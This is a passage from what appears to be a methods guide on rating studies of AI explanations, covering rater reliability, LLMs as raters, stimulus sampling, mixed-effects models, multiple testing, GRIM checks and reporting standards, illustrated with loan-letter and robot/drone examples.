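When each rater scores each explanation only once, researchers can't separate a rater's taste in explanations from careless scoring. Both contribute to the residual variance, as *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* explains for the equivalent case of raters who each assess a patient once. Having raters score some explanations again separates the two, because scores that reflect taste should stay similar.

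In the refusal-letter example, the remainder was 0.75. If all of it were carelessness, a rater's first and second scores for the same letter would share only the variance for explanations and severity, so they would correlate at (0.15 + 0.30)/1.20, or about 0.38. If 0.50 of that 0.75 were stable taste, the correlation would be 0.95/1.20, or about 0.79. The reliability across raters would be 0.125 in both cases, but the study would need more careful raters in the first case and a closer look at which raters prefer which explanations in the second.

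In *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) checked crowdworkers' consistency by having each worker rate five explanations of commonsense answers from one to five stars, then rate the first explanation again. They discarded the ratings of anyone whose two scores differed by more than one star. They allowed a one-star change because a worker might reasonably reconsider the first explanation after seeing the others.

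The check, which added a sixth rating to every five, was lenient. Two random scores from 1 to 5 differ by no more than one star 52% of the time (13 of the 25 possible pairs), so about half of random clickers would pass. Someone who always gave four stars would pass every time. Requiring three independent repeats would reduce a random clicker's chance to about 14%, but would make the task longer and duller. Raters may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A longer gap between the two ratings helps, but it also gives raters more time to change their minds.

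### Language models as extra raters

Adding raters is the most direct remedy for noisy ratings, but the refusal-letter example needs 28 raters per letter to reach a reliability of 0.8. Language models are much cheaper, so researchers have tested whether they can replace some of the human raters. One such study, *ACORN*, contains 3,500 explanations of answers to commonsense questions. Five people rated each explanation on eight criteria, including whether its facts were true, how much new information it gave and whether it contained anything unnecessary. The tests used 2024 models such as GPT-4o, so the models' scores are now mainly of historical interest.

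When one of those models replaced a randomly chosen person, agreement within the panel usually stayed the same or rose slightly, so the model seemed to behave like another human rater. But GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the majority verdict of the five people. The models were weakest at judging unnecessary information, which human raters also find difficult, and no model correlated above 0.54 on that criterion.

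Brassard and colleagues then tested smaller panels. Adding a model to two human raters raised the correlation with the original verdict from about 0.81 to 0.83, while adding a third person raised it to 0.89. With three people on the panel, adding the model slightly lowered the correlation. This comparison favours people, because the original verdict included the added person's votes. Even so, a gain of only 0.02 makes the model a poor replacement for a human rater.

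Newer models may match human verdicts better, but a higher correlation would not make their errors independent. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each new rater makes separate errors, which averaging can cancel. Ten runs of the same model are likely to repeat many of the same errors, and different models may share some too, so their scores could agree closely and still be wrong in the same direction.

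In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) had two cybersecurity experts and two language models rate 71 short explanations with the same rubric and justify each score. The models' justifications were closer to each other in meaning than the experts' were, and the experts' justifications varied even when they gave the same score. One expert might give a 3 for a missing step and the other a 3 for an irrelevant sentence, and their scores would still agree. With only two evaluators of each kind, the study can't show how experts or models behave in general, and the models' similar style may partly explain why their justifications were so close. Still, it is worth calculating agreement among the human raters separately, because adding two similar models could raise a panel's alpha without improving its scores.

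## Generalising across participants and scenarios

Adding raters makes the average score for one letter more reliable, but it doesn't show how people would rate a different letter. Väth and colleagues' classroom experiment on irrelevant neuroscience had 887 students but only one topic, and its result went against the general pattern. Adding students would have made the result for that topic more precise, but the experiment would have needed more topics to show that the result was unusual.

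A rating study samples both participants and scenarios. The participants represent everyone who might read the system's explanations, and the scenarios represent all the cases the system might have to explain. When researchers calculate a standard error or a p-value, they usually allow for chance in the choice of participants, but they often treat the scenarios as the only ones they could have chosen.

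### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists who study language recognised this problem early. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised it in 1964. Herbert H. Clark made it famous in 1973 with *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs, and times 50 people on ten nouns and ten verbs. A conventional test compares the average difference in reading time with how much the difference varies from person to person. If the result is significant, a new group of people would probably show a similar difference with the same 20 words. But the researcher wants a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, and these ten nouns may just be shorter or more familiar than these ten verbs. The test treats people as a random factor (a sample from a larger population) and words as a fixed factor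 (the only ones of interest).

Clark's remedy uses two F statistics. F₁ compares the difference with its variation across people, and F₂ compares it with its variation across words. They combine as

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

which is always smaller than either, so a result has to hold across both people and words to be significant. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that in extreme cases F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that min F′ is too cautious when the effect varies little between people or the words differ little.

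Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, extend the argument to any experiment in which people respond to a set of items, such as faces or word lists. They suggest that many psychological findings fail to replicate because researchers ignore the sampling of items. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison between five highly variable people in one condition and five in another, yet many accept an equally weak comparison between stimuli.

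### More people or more scenarios?

Suppose that a lender wants to compare short and long refusal letters, and that everyone in its study rates both kinds in every scenario. For each person and scenario, the researchers subtract the rating of the short letter from that of the long one. This difference has four parts:

difference = average effect + person's departure + scenario's departure + remainder

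A person's departure is how much more, or less, that person favours long letters than people in general do. A scenario's departure is how much more, or less, the long letter helps in that scenario than on average. Let a be the variance of the departures across people, b their variance across scenarios and c the variance of the remainder. With n people and m scenarios, the study averages n personal departures, m scenario departures and nm remainders. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by their number, so

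variance of the mean difference = a/n + b/m + c/(nm)

Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula for this design. Recruiting more people reduces a/n and c/(nm), but has no effect on b/m.

Take a = 0.25, b = 0.16 and c = 1. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| People | Scenarios | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.090 |

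Recruiting 900 more people lowers the standard error by only 6%, while writing 24 more scenarios almost halves it. With six scenarios, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.16/6), or 0.163, however many people take part.

A researcher who leaves out b/m would calculate a standard error of 0.065 for 100 people and six scenarios, just over a third of the correct figure. Even if long letters had no advantage on average, the researcher would find a significant difference about 47% of the time instead of 5%. With 1,000 people, the rate would rise to about 81%, because the extra people would reduce the incorrect standard error to 0.020 but barely change the correct one.

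The number of scenarios also limits a study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose long letters score 0.3 points higher on average. With six scenarios, a correct test would detect this only about a third of the time, even with unlimited participants. With 100 participants and 30 scenarios, it would do so about 90% of the time. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* explains that ordinary power calculations assume stimuli add no random variation, so they miss this limit. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

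Few participants would want to rate two letters in each of 30 scenarios. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing a large set of items among groups of people. For example, five groups of 20 people could each rate a different set of six scenarios. Each person would rate the same number of scenarios as in the six-scenario study, but the standard error would be 0.097, almost as low as if everyone had rated all 30. The lender could also lower b by choosing very similar scenarios, but the result would then apply only to scenarios like those.

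### Six scenarios with a robot and a drone

Winikoff's study of a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone shows how much the choice of scenario can matter. One group of participants read full explanations, which listed all the goals, beliefs and preferences behind an action. A second group read contrastive explanations, which gave only the reasons for choosing that action over an alternative, and a third read none. When the robot started by taking ingredients from the cupboard, the full explanation gave five reasons, including that the robot wanted to make pancakes. The contrastive explanation gave only one, that all the ingredients were at home.

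Of the original 161 participants, 104 remained. The published averages imply that 35 of them read full explanations and 34 read contrastive ones, so the other 35 read none. Winikoff combined the readers' answers to Hoffman's seven items into a quality score and analysed the level of detail separately. At the end, all 104 participants saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

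| Scenario | Quality ratings, p | Detail ratings, p | Preferred explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot fetches ingredients | 0.15 | 0.83 | Contrastive (p = 0.002) |
| 2. Robot mixes by hand | 0.22 | 0.45 | Contrastive (p = 0.0001) |
| 3. Robot flips pancake with spatula | 1.0 | 0.10 | Full (p = 0.004) |
| 4. Drone heads for charging station | 0.79 | 0.95 | Full (p = 0.000009) |
| 5. Drone hands over supplies | 0.81 | 0.53 | No significant preference (p = 0.29) |
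| 6. Drone heads for supply depot | 0.68 | 0.47 | Split (p = 0.81) |

Ratings of quality and detail did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation in any scenario, but participants' preferences reversed from one scenario to another. In the supply depot scenario, the answers had two peaks, so participants were divided rather than indifferent.

According to Winikoff, the contrastive explanation in the spatula scenario answered a question that readers weren't asking. It mentioned only that the robot had a spatula, which explains why the robot didn't flip the pancake by throwing it. Readers who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the full explanation mentioned. The charging scenario probably has the same problem. Its contrastive explanation left out the drone's low battery and gave only the fact that the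 drone wasn't at the charging station yet.

The full explanation also contains an apparent slip in both delivery scenarios. It mentions guiding the first responder, although the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. Readers who noticed this may have liked the full explanation less because of the error, not its length. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that using too few stimuli threatens not only generalisation but also construct validity, meaning that the experiment may not be varying what the researchers think it varies. If a study had only one scenario, researchers could not separate the effect of such a slip from the effect of the explanation type.

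People had clear preferences but gave similar ratings. The preference question was a more sensitive test, since all 104 people answered it and each compared the two explanations directly, whereas the ratings compared two groups of about 35. Someone who sees only one explanation also has nothing to compare it with, so a version with one reason and a version with five might each seem about right. The test for level of detail may also have missed a difference if Winikoff entered the answers in order from too little to too much, because complaints in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

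Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, with median scores of 3.5 and 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). But six scenarios from two systems are a small sample for a conclusion about autonomous systems in general, and the number of systems matters more here than the number of scenarios. Winikoff had a much larger sample when measuring how much shorter contrastive explanations are, because a program generated 1,000 random decision structures. Those structures had no content that a person could judge, so the human study needed scenarios written by hand, which take far more work.

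### The 27 people with inconsistent trust answers

Winikoff excluded about a fifth of the participants who had passed both attention checks because their trust ratings were inconsistent. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after every scenario, and answered a longer set of trust questions on a five-point scale after finishing with each system. Winikoff converted both measures to scores out of 10 and excluded anyone whose two scores differed by 2 or more for either system.

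This limit is strict because a difference of 2 out of 10 is less than one and a half steps on the seven-point scale. A careful participant could easily have a reason for such a difference. For example, someone might trust the robot to fetch ingredients but doubt it after seeing how it flips a pancake. Excluding such people makes the scores more consistent, but the results then describe people whose trust is steady.

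Excluding people because of answers they gave after reading the explanations is also risky. If full explanations made some readers' trust waver, more of those readers would be excluded from the full group than from the others, and random assignment would no longer guarantee comparable groups. The final groups were almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but they could still contain different kinds of people. The attention checks carry less of this risk. In one, participants had to say whether the system could hypnotise mice with its eyes, and the type of explanation is unlikely to affect that answer. Repeating the analysis with the 27 excluded people added back would show whether the exclusions changed the results.

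Of the 104 remaining participants, 72 were under 35 and 66 reported some programming experience. Participants' general trust in technology correlated at 0.52 with their trust in the robot, so a more sceptical sample would probably have trusted the robot less. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the comparison between explanation types. But if the difference between full and contrastive explanations matters more or less to sceptical people, the size of the effect will depend on who takes part.

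### Six tests per question

With about 35 people in each group, Winikoff had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, or about 0.8 of a point on a five-point item with a standard deviation of 1.2. The chance of missing a true difference of half a point was about 60%. The non-significant results for quality and detail are therefore weak evidence that readers judged the two types equally good.

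Testing each scenario separately also raises the risk of a false positive. If explanation type had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The same people rated all six scenarios, so the tests are not fully independent and the true figure is probably lower, but still well above 5%.

Holm's method controls this risk. It compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6 (about 0.0083), the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Winikoff used it for comparisons among the three groups but not across the six scenarios. Applying it across the scenarios changes several results:

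| Question | Scenarios significant as published | Scenarios significant after Holm's method |
|---|---|---|
| Which explanation do people prefer? | 4 | 4 |
| Did the system do the right thing? (contrastive against full) | 2 | 1 |
| Did the system do the right thing? (full against none) | 2 | 0 |
| Do people feel they understand the decision? (contrastive against full) | 1 | 0 |

The reversal of preferences is therefore well supported. The evidence is weaker for the surprising result that people who read full explanations were less confident in the system's actions than people who read none.

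A single test of the average effect is sometimes better than correcting six separate tests. When Winikoff compared contrastive with full explanations on whether the system had done the right thing, five of the six p-values were below 0.08. If all five differences favoured contrastive explanations, a single test could provide stronger evidence than any of the separate ones. It would have to account for the same people and scenarios appearing many times in the data.

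### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model does this by estimating the average effect together with its variation across people and scenarios. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + effect of explanation type + person's severity + scenario's baseline + person's departure from the average effect + scenario's departure from the average effect + remainder

The effect of explanation type is a fixed effect, because the researchers want to know about those particular types. The terms for people and scenarios are random effects. Severity and baseline are called random intercepts, and the departures from the average effect are random slopes. In the statistical language R, researchers can write the model for the lender's study as

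`rating ~ type + (type | person) + (type | scenario)`

If they code the two types as −½ and +½, the variances of the random slopes are a and b in the earlier formula. In a study like Winikoff's, where each person sees only one type, they can't estimate how the effect varies between people, so `(type | person)` becomes `(1 | person)`.

Random slopes for scenarios are easy to leave out. A model with only random intercepts allows some scenarios to receive higher ratings than others, but it assumes that explanation type has the same effect in all of them. If the effect varies as much as the preferences of Winikoff's participants did, the model's standard error will be much too small. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), an earlier paper by Judd, Westfall and Kenny, illustrates the advantages of mixed models with several well-known psychological data sets.

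Mixed models also have practical advantages. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial, notes that researchers can use every rating without averaging first and that missing ratings cause fewer problems. But no model can make up for having few scenarios. Even if researchers knew the effect in each of six scenarios exactly, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation across scenarios would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times their estimate. Complex models can also fail to converge, meaning the software can't settle on an estimate. Judd and colleagues suggest simplifying such a model by dropping complicated interactions that are probably absent. Dropping the scenario slopes just to make the model converge would repeat the original mistake.

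### Why 408 ratings are not 408 observations

Repeated ratings can make a study look much larger than it is. Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Better Software Explanations*, tested a tool that helps developers answer users' questions about software. Six developers answered questions from app reviews, half of them by hand and half with the tool, which combined a language model with a style guideline. The researchers selected 12 pairs of answers, each with one written by hand and one with the tool. Seventeen people rated their satisfaction with both answers in every pair, which gave 17 × 12 × 2 = 408 ratings, or 204 comparisons.

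Participants preferred the answer written with the tool in 117 comparisons and the handwritten one in 54, with 33 ties. The strength of this evidence depends on the unit of analysis. The table shows the results of a sign test on the published counts. The test ignores ties and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both outcomes were equally likely.

| Unit of analysis | Favoured the tool | Favoured handwriting | p |
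|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 117 | 54 | 0.000002 |
| Participant | 14 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Pair of answers | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |

The p-value for the comparisons is far too small because it was calculated as if they were independent, although each person made 12 of them and each pair of texts appears in 17. With the variances from the lender's example, the standard error for 17 people and 12 pairs would be 0.181, but treating the 204 comparisons as independent would give 0.083.

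Obaidi and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating each participant's median rating for each kind of answer and comparing the medians across the 17 participants (p = 0.003). This is good evidence that similar people would prefer the tool's versions of these 12 answers, but much weaker evidence about other answers, since a split of nine to three is quite likely to occur by chance.

The developers who wrote the answers are a third sample. Each developer answered a given question only once, so the two answers in a pair came from different people, and one of them may have been a better writer. All six worked for the same company. The researchers did use a mixed model for the time taken to write the answers, with random intercepts for developers and questions. They estimated that the tool cut writing time by about 37%, but with only 36 answers the result was not significant (p = 0.065).

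### When only the tested scenarios matter

Some researchers may reply that they care only about the scenarios they tested. Treating stimuli as fixed is not always an error (R-bloggers). If the lender uses exactly six standard letters in each format and tests them all, it has no other letters to generalise to. The term b/m then doesn't belong in the formula, and 0.065 is the correct standard error.

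Most published studies can't use this defence, because their conclusions go beyond their own scenarios. A reader of Winikoff's paper wants to know whether contrastive explanations increase trust, not just whether the six tested did. Winikoff calls for tests with other scenarios and systems. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists often make sweeping claims that have little connection to the quantities they estimated. Researchers who want the smaller standard error have to limit their conclusions to the scenarios they tested, including in the title and abstract. Even the lender could no longer rely on such a conclusion after rewriting its letters.

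A stronger objection is that researchers rarely choose scenarios at random. They write a few that seem clear or typical, so it is hard to say what population these represent. But people who sign up to Prolific are not a random sample of loan applicants either, and researchers still calculate standard errors across them. In both cases, the standard error leaves out the uncertainty from using an unrepresentative sample, so researchers should treat it as a minimum. The lender could get a more representative set of scenarios by drawing them at random from last year's refusals.

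Researchers should also examine the variation between scenarios, not only the average. Liedeker's correlations changed sign between predictions about mushrooms and predictions about obesity, and an average across Winikoff's six scenarios would hide the reversal in preferences. A designer would learn more by finding out why preferences reversed. One possible reason is that readers dislike contrastive explanations that leave out what triggered the action, such as a low battery or a pancake that is ready to flip. Researchers could test this by writing 15 scenarios in which the explanation leaves out the trigger and 15 in which it doesn't, then comparing them.

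## What a study should report

A paper might report how people rated its AI explanations in a single line:

> Detail M = 3.4, SD = 1.2; irrelevance M = 2.6, SD = 1.3; accuracy M = 3.9, SD = 1.0.

M is the mean and SD the standard deviation. A reader can't tell from this line whether the scores are good. If raters marked "has sufficient detail" from 1 to 5, a mean of 3.4 shows mild agreement. If the scale ran from 1 (too little) to 5 (too much), they found slightly too much detail. On a seven-point agreement scale, 3.4 is below the midpoint. The irrelevance score is just as ambiguous. If 2.6 is the average of the raters' original answers on a five-point scale, they leaned towards finding no irrelevant content. If the researchers had already reversed the scores, the original answers averaged 6 − 2.6 = 3.4, so raters leaned towards finding some.

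The accuracy score could be about the facts, the reason, the decision or the system's track record, and raters may have had no evidence about any of them. A reader also can't tell from the score whether five people read one explanation or 500 people read 50, how many people the researchers excluded, or whether the ratings vary because the explanations differ or because the raters do.

### The same result in full

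Suppose that the line came from a study of loan refusal letters. The researchers could have written this instead (all the figures are invented):

> We drew ten letters at random from the 2,300 that the lender sent to refused applicants last year. Through an online panel, we recruited 46 adults who had applied for a loan in the past two years. We excluded six who failed an attention check that we had chosen in advance. The other 40 each read all ten letters in random order and rated their agreement with three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). We did not reverse any scores, so a high score for irrelevant content is bad. Participants saw the applicant's question and the letter but no records, so the third statement measures perceived accuracy. Staff compared the letters with the system's decision log and found a false reason in one letter, which had a mean perceived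 accuracy of 4.2. The seven letters that gave a figure, such as a debt ratio, averaged 3.7 for detail, and the other three averaged 2.7. Adding back the six excluded people changed no mean by more than 0.05. The questionnaire, the letters (without names) and every rating are in the online supplement.

| Statement | Ratings of 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Mean (SD) | 95% interval for the mean | Lowest and highest letter means | Reliability, ICC(2,40) |
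|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The letter has enough detail" | 32 / 70 / 88 / 126 / 84 | 3.40 (1.22) | 2.95 to 3.85 | 2.5, 4.3 | 0.92 |
| "The letter contains irrelevant content" | 100 / 120 / 60 / 80 / 40 | 2.60 (1.32) | 2.32 to 2.88 | 2.2, 3.1 | 0.52 |
| "The statements in the letter are true" | 12 / 24 / 76 / 168 / 120 | 3.90 (1.00) | 3.67 to 4.13 | 3.5, 4.3 | 0.67 |

The means and standard deviations haven't changed, but a designer can now use them. Letters without figures should include some. In 120 of 400 ratings, raters agreed that the letter contained irrelevant content, so padding is worth investigating. However, a reliability of 0.52 is too low to rank the letters on irrelevance. Raters also believed the letter with the false reason slightly more than the average letter.

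The intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling both people and letters. Treating the 400 detail ratings as independent would have given an interval of 3.28 to 3.52, about a quarter as wide as the correct one.

### What to include, and why

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of each item and the labels on its scale | Hoffman's accuracy item is about the software, so its one-word label misleads readers |
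| Any reversing or recoding | Without it, readers can't be sure what the signs of Liedeker's correlations mean |
| Who the raters were and what they could see or check | Nobody can recognise a false reason from the letter alone |
| Numbers of people, scenarios and ratings per scenario | 400 ratings could come from 400 people and one letter, or from four people and 100 letters |
| Exclusions, the reason for each, and the results without them | Exclusions can remove a third of the responses and leave an unusually consistent group |
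| The number of raters who chose each answer | A mean of 3 can describe general indifference or an even split |
| Results for each scenario | An average can hide preferences that reverse between scenarios |
| Reliability, with the formula named | The same ratings can give an ICC of 0.125 or 0.90 |
| Intervals that allow for both samples | Extra raters can't make up for having few scenarios |
| The individual ratings | Other researchers can repeat the analysis with different choices |

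Labelling raters "expert" or "lay" is seldom enough. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends reporting their expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis. According to the survey, most studies leave some of this out, and most measure only how much participants think they know. A loan study could also ask a few factual questions, such as what a debt ratio is. People who overestimate their knowledge may also overestimate how well they can judge an explanation's accuracy.

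The individual ratings are most useful in a file with one row per rating. Each row should contain the original score, the participant, scenario and item codes, the scenario's position in the session, and whether the researchers excluded the participant. Another researcher could then recalculate everything in the table above.

Privacy can prevent full publication, since a refusal letter may identify the applicant, and a rater's age, job and comments may together identify the rater. Removing comments and grouping ages is often enough to protect raters. For the remaining cases, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI evaluations, sensibly recommends that researchers provide the materials needed to repeat the study or explain why they can't. If they keep some materials private, they should explain how they store them and how someone could audit them later.

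### Checking printed means

Readers can catch some errors in published mean ratings with a calculator, using the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. If the ratings are whole numbers, their total is too, so a correct mean must be a whole number divided by the number of ratings.

For example, suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.47 from 28 people who each gave a whole-number rating. Multiplying gives a total of 97.16, but the true total must be a whole number. The nearest possible totals, 97 and 98, give means of 3.46 and 3.50, so no set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 3.47.

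The same arithmetic can recover missing information. Winikoff asked people whether the robot had done what it should and reported means for the first scenario of 2.852941 after contrastive explanations and 2.342857 after full ones. The results section doesn't give the group sizes, but 2.852941 is 97/34 and 2.342857 is 82/35, and no smaller groups fit. Doubling the groups would also fit, but 68 and 70 people would exceed the 104 in the study. The group sizes given earlier, 34 and 35, come from this calculation.

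The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "unsure", and the results section doesn't say which number each received either. The natural guess is 3 for yes, 2 for unsure and 1 for no. If so, a total of 97 means that between 29 and 31 of the 34 people in the contrastive group answered yes. The total of 82 is much less informative, because it could come from 12 yes and 23 unsure answers, or from 23 yes, 1 unsure and 11 no. In the first case, full explanations left most readers uncertain, and in the second, they convinced nearly a third that the robot was wrong. Reporting the number of yes, no and unsure answers in each group would show which happened.

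A wrong mean can pass the GRIM test. With 28 ratings, about 28% of all two-decimal means are possible, so a misprint has a fair chance of passing. With 100 or more ratings, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test can't detect errors. For means with one decimal, like those at the start of this section, this happens from ten ratings. Averages over several items are also harder to check, because seven items answered by 28 people give 196 scores. Hoffman's impossible mean total of 42.75 passes too, since it equals 171/4.

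A similar test, called GRIMMER, applies to standard deviations. If five ratings from 1 to 5 have a mean of exactly 4, the only possible standard deviations are 0, 0.71, 1.00, 1.22, 1.41 and 1.73. A paper that reported 1.30 would contain a mistake somewhere. Readers with many figures to check can use the R package scrutiny, whose documentation includes a guide to *GRIM*. The package also includes GRIMMER, which checks the mean first.

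Failing either test is a reason to ask the researchers for an explanation, but it doesn't prove misconduct. Some participants may have skipped the question, which changes the number to divide by, or someone may have mistyped a digit.

### Forms and templates

Researchers can use an existing form to report their study. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced one for studies in which people judge the output of language software. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the current version, an online form with five parts: the paper and its materials, the system, the sample and study design, the qualities rated, and ethics. Researchers complete the fourth part once for each quality. They copy in the exact question and definition that raters saw, list the possible answers and describe how they turned the answers into scores.

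Several questions in the form address problems that affect ratings of explanations. Researchers have to state how they chose the outputs, such as randomly or by hand. They also have to classify each quality. A "correctness" quality is one for which they can describe a perfect output. With a "feature", such as Belz and Thomson's example of how specific a text is, more can be better or worse depending on the context. Level of detail is also a feature, so anyone filling in the form for an item on "sufficient detail" may notice that the item can't record excess.

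Belz and Thomson also warn that two studies may use the same name for different qualities. To match a quality to a standard list of definitions, researchers should rely first on the exact question, then on what raters saw on the screen, the definition, the training and, last, the name. By that rule, Hoffman's accuracy item would go under the reliability of the software.

The form covers methods better than results. It has separate fields for agreement between raters and for each rater's agreement with themselves, but none for the distribution of scores, the results for each scenario or the number of ratings per explanation. Researchers leave excluded people out of the number of raters, so the number excluded can easily go unreported. A study that uses the form still needs a results table like the one above.

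Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form and registering it publicly before collecting any ratings, so that researchers can't choose the exclusion rule that gives the best result. They acknowledge that the form takes time, especially on first use, but believe the benefits far outweigh this, though they measure neither the time nor the benefits. Much of their experience comes from repeating other people's studies, including in the project that led to Loakman and Lin's repeat of the fact-checking rankings.

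*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports the results of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, on study designs that researchers could reuse. It describes each quality in a short template with a definition, a source (such as people or the model) and a type (subjective or objective). It has templates for perceived understanding, trust and faithfulness, among others, but none for level of detail or irrelevant content. A researcher could easily add more templates, and writing those for perceived and factual accuracy side by side would make the two hard to confuse. For perceived accuracy, the definition might be "how far readers believe the letter's statements", with people as the source and "subjective" as the type. For factual accuracy, the source would be the applicant's records and the type would be "objective".

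Stumpf and colleagues also outline three studies, on medical images, hiring and intensive care. In the intensive-care study, nurses choose which patient gets a free bed, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that is right 80% of the time. The researchers would report the nurses' performance separately for right and wrong advice, which would show whether an explanation led nurses to follow wrong advice. A study of loan letters could likewise report perceived accuracy separately for true and false letters.

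The outlines need more work before anyone can reuse them exactly. The intensive-care outline gives the number of patients nurses choose among as five in one passage and ten in another, leaves the number of decisions as "X", and omits the wording of the questionnaire items. To repeat such a study, a researcher would need the finished materials as well as the outline.

### How uneven practice is

Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024) reviewed 73 user studies that compared explanations, in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*. Only 19 used an evaluation framework, such as a questionnaire or scale, that another study in the sample also used. Most researchers created their own methods, and even those who shared a framework applied it differently. Together, the studies measured 30 aspects of explanations, many of which overlapped.

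The figure of 19 partly depends on which studies were in the sample. A study with a well-tested scale would not count if no other study in the sample had used that scale. The review also excluded explanations of images and of robots' actions, so it would have left out Winikoff's study, which used Hoffman's items. Even so, if participants in one study rate "sufficient detail" and those in another rate "appropriate detail and complexity", nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the explanations or the questions.

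Using the same scale as other studies isn't always better, because a widely used item can still be a poor one. Researchers who need a new item could also include an established one, which adds one question per explanation. Readers could then see how the two sets of answers relate.

Reviews can also make practice look better than it is, because reviewers have to leave out studies they can't understand. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, included 82 user studies but excluded another 19 papers because their descriptions lacked details needed for the review.

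A paper can mention users without including a user study. In the search behind *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 253 papers referred to things like human studies or user feedback, but only about half included a human evaluation.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), another review, found weaknesses in the methods of many user studies and called for standard reporting guidelines. The Human Evaluation Datasheet had already existed for four years. It comes from research on language software, which may be why it has not become standard for studies of explanations, but most of its questions apply to them unchanged. Explainable-AI researchers could adopt it and add the missing fields for results.

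### What a small study can claim

Many researchers can recruit only a few suitable raters, especially if they need nurses or loan officers. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that paid participants could play job applicants, but doubt that they could convincingly play hiring managers. Twelve real loan officers may therefore be more useful than 200 people pretending to be loan officers, as long as the researchers don't draw conclusions that would require a sample of 200.

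A small study is good at finding faults. If a fifth of all readers would notice that a letter omits the lender's limit, there is about a 93% chance that at least one of 12 raters will notice (1 − 0.8¹²). The researchers should ask raters for comments, because one clear complaint can justify a correction. They can also print every score, since 12 scores fit on one line.

The same study gives only weak evidence that a letter has no faults. Even if 22% of similar readers would object to something, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 12 raters would. If no rater objects, the researchers can report that result, but not that readers in general find the letter clear.

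Averages are also imprecise. With 12 raters and a standard deviation of 1.2, a mean of 3.4 has a 95% interval of about 2.6 to 4.2, before allowing for the choice of letters. If six people rate one version of a letter and six rate another, the difference between their means is uncertain by about 1.5 points in either direction, so the study would detect only a very large difference. To claim that the versions are equally good, researchers need to choose the largest difference they consider unimportant and show that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit in either direction. Shymanski and colleagues set the limit at half a point.

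If a study has only one scenario, the researchers should name it in the abstract and write "raters of this letter" instead of "users". They should also avoid comparing subgroups, such as the four oldest raters with the other eight.

Small studies are more valuable if other researchers can combine them. Suppose three teams each ask 12 loan officers to rate a different set of five letters, using the same wording and scale, and publish every rating. Together they would have 36 raters and 15 letters, enough for a rough estimate of how much ratings vary between letters. If each team wrote its own items and published only means and standard deviations, nobody could make that estimate from the combined data.
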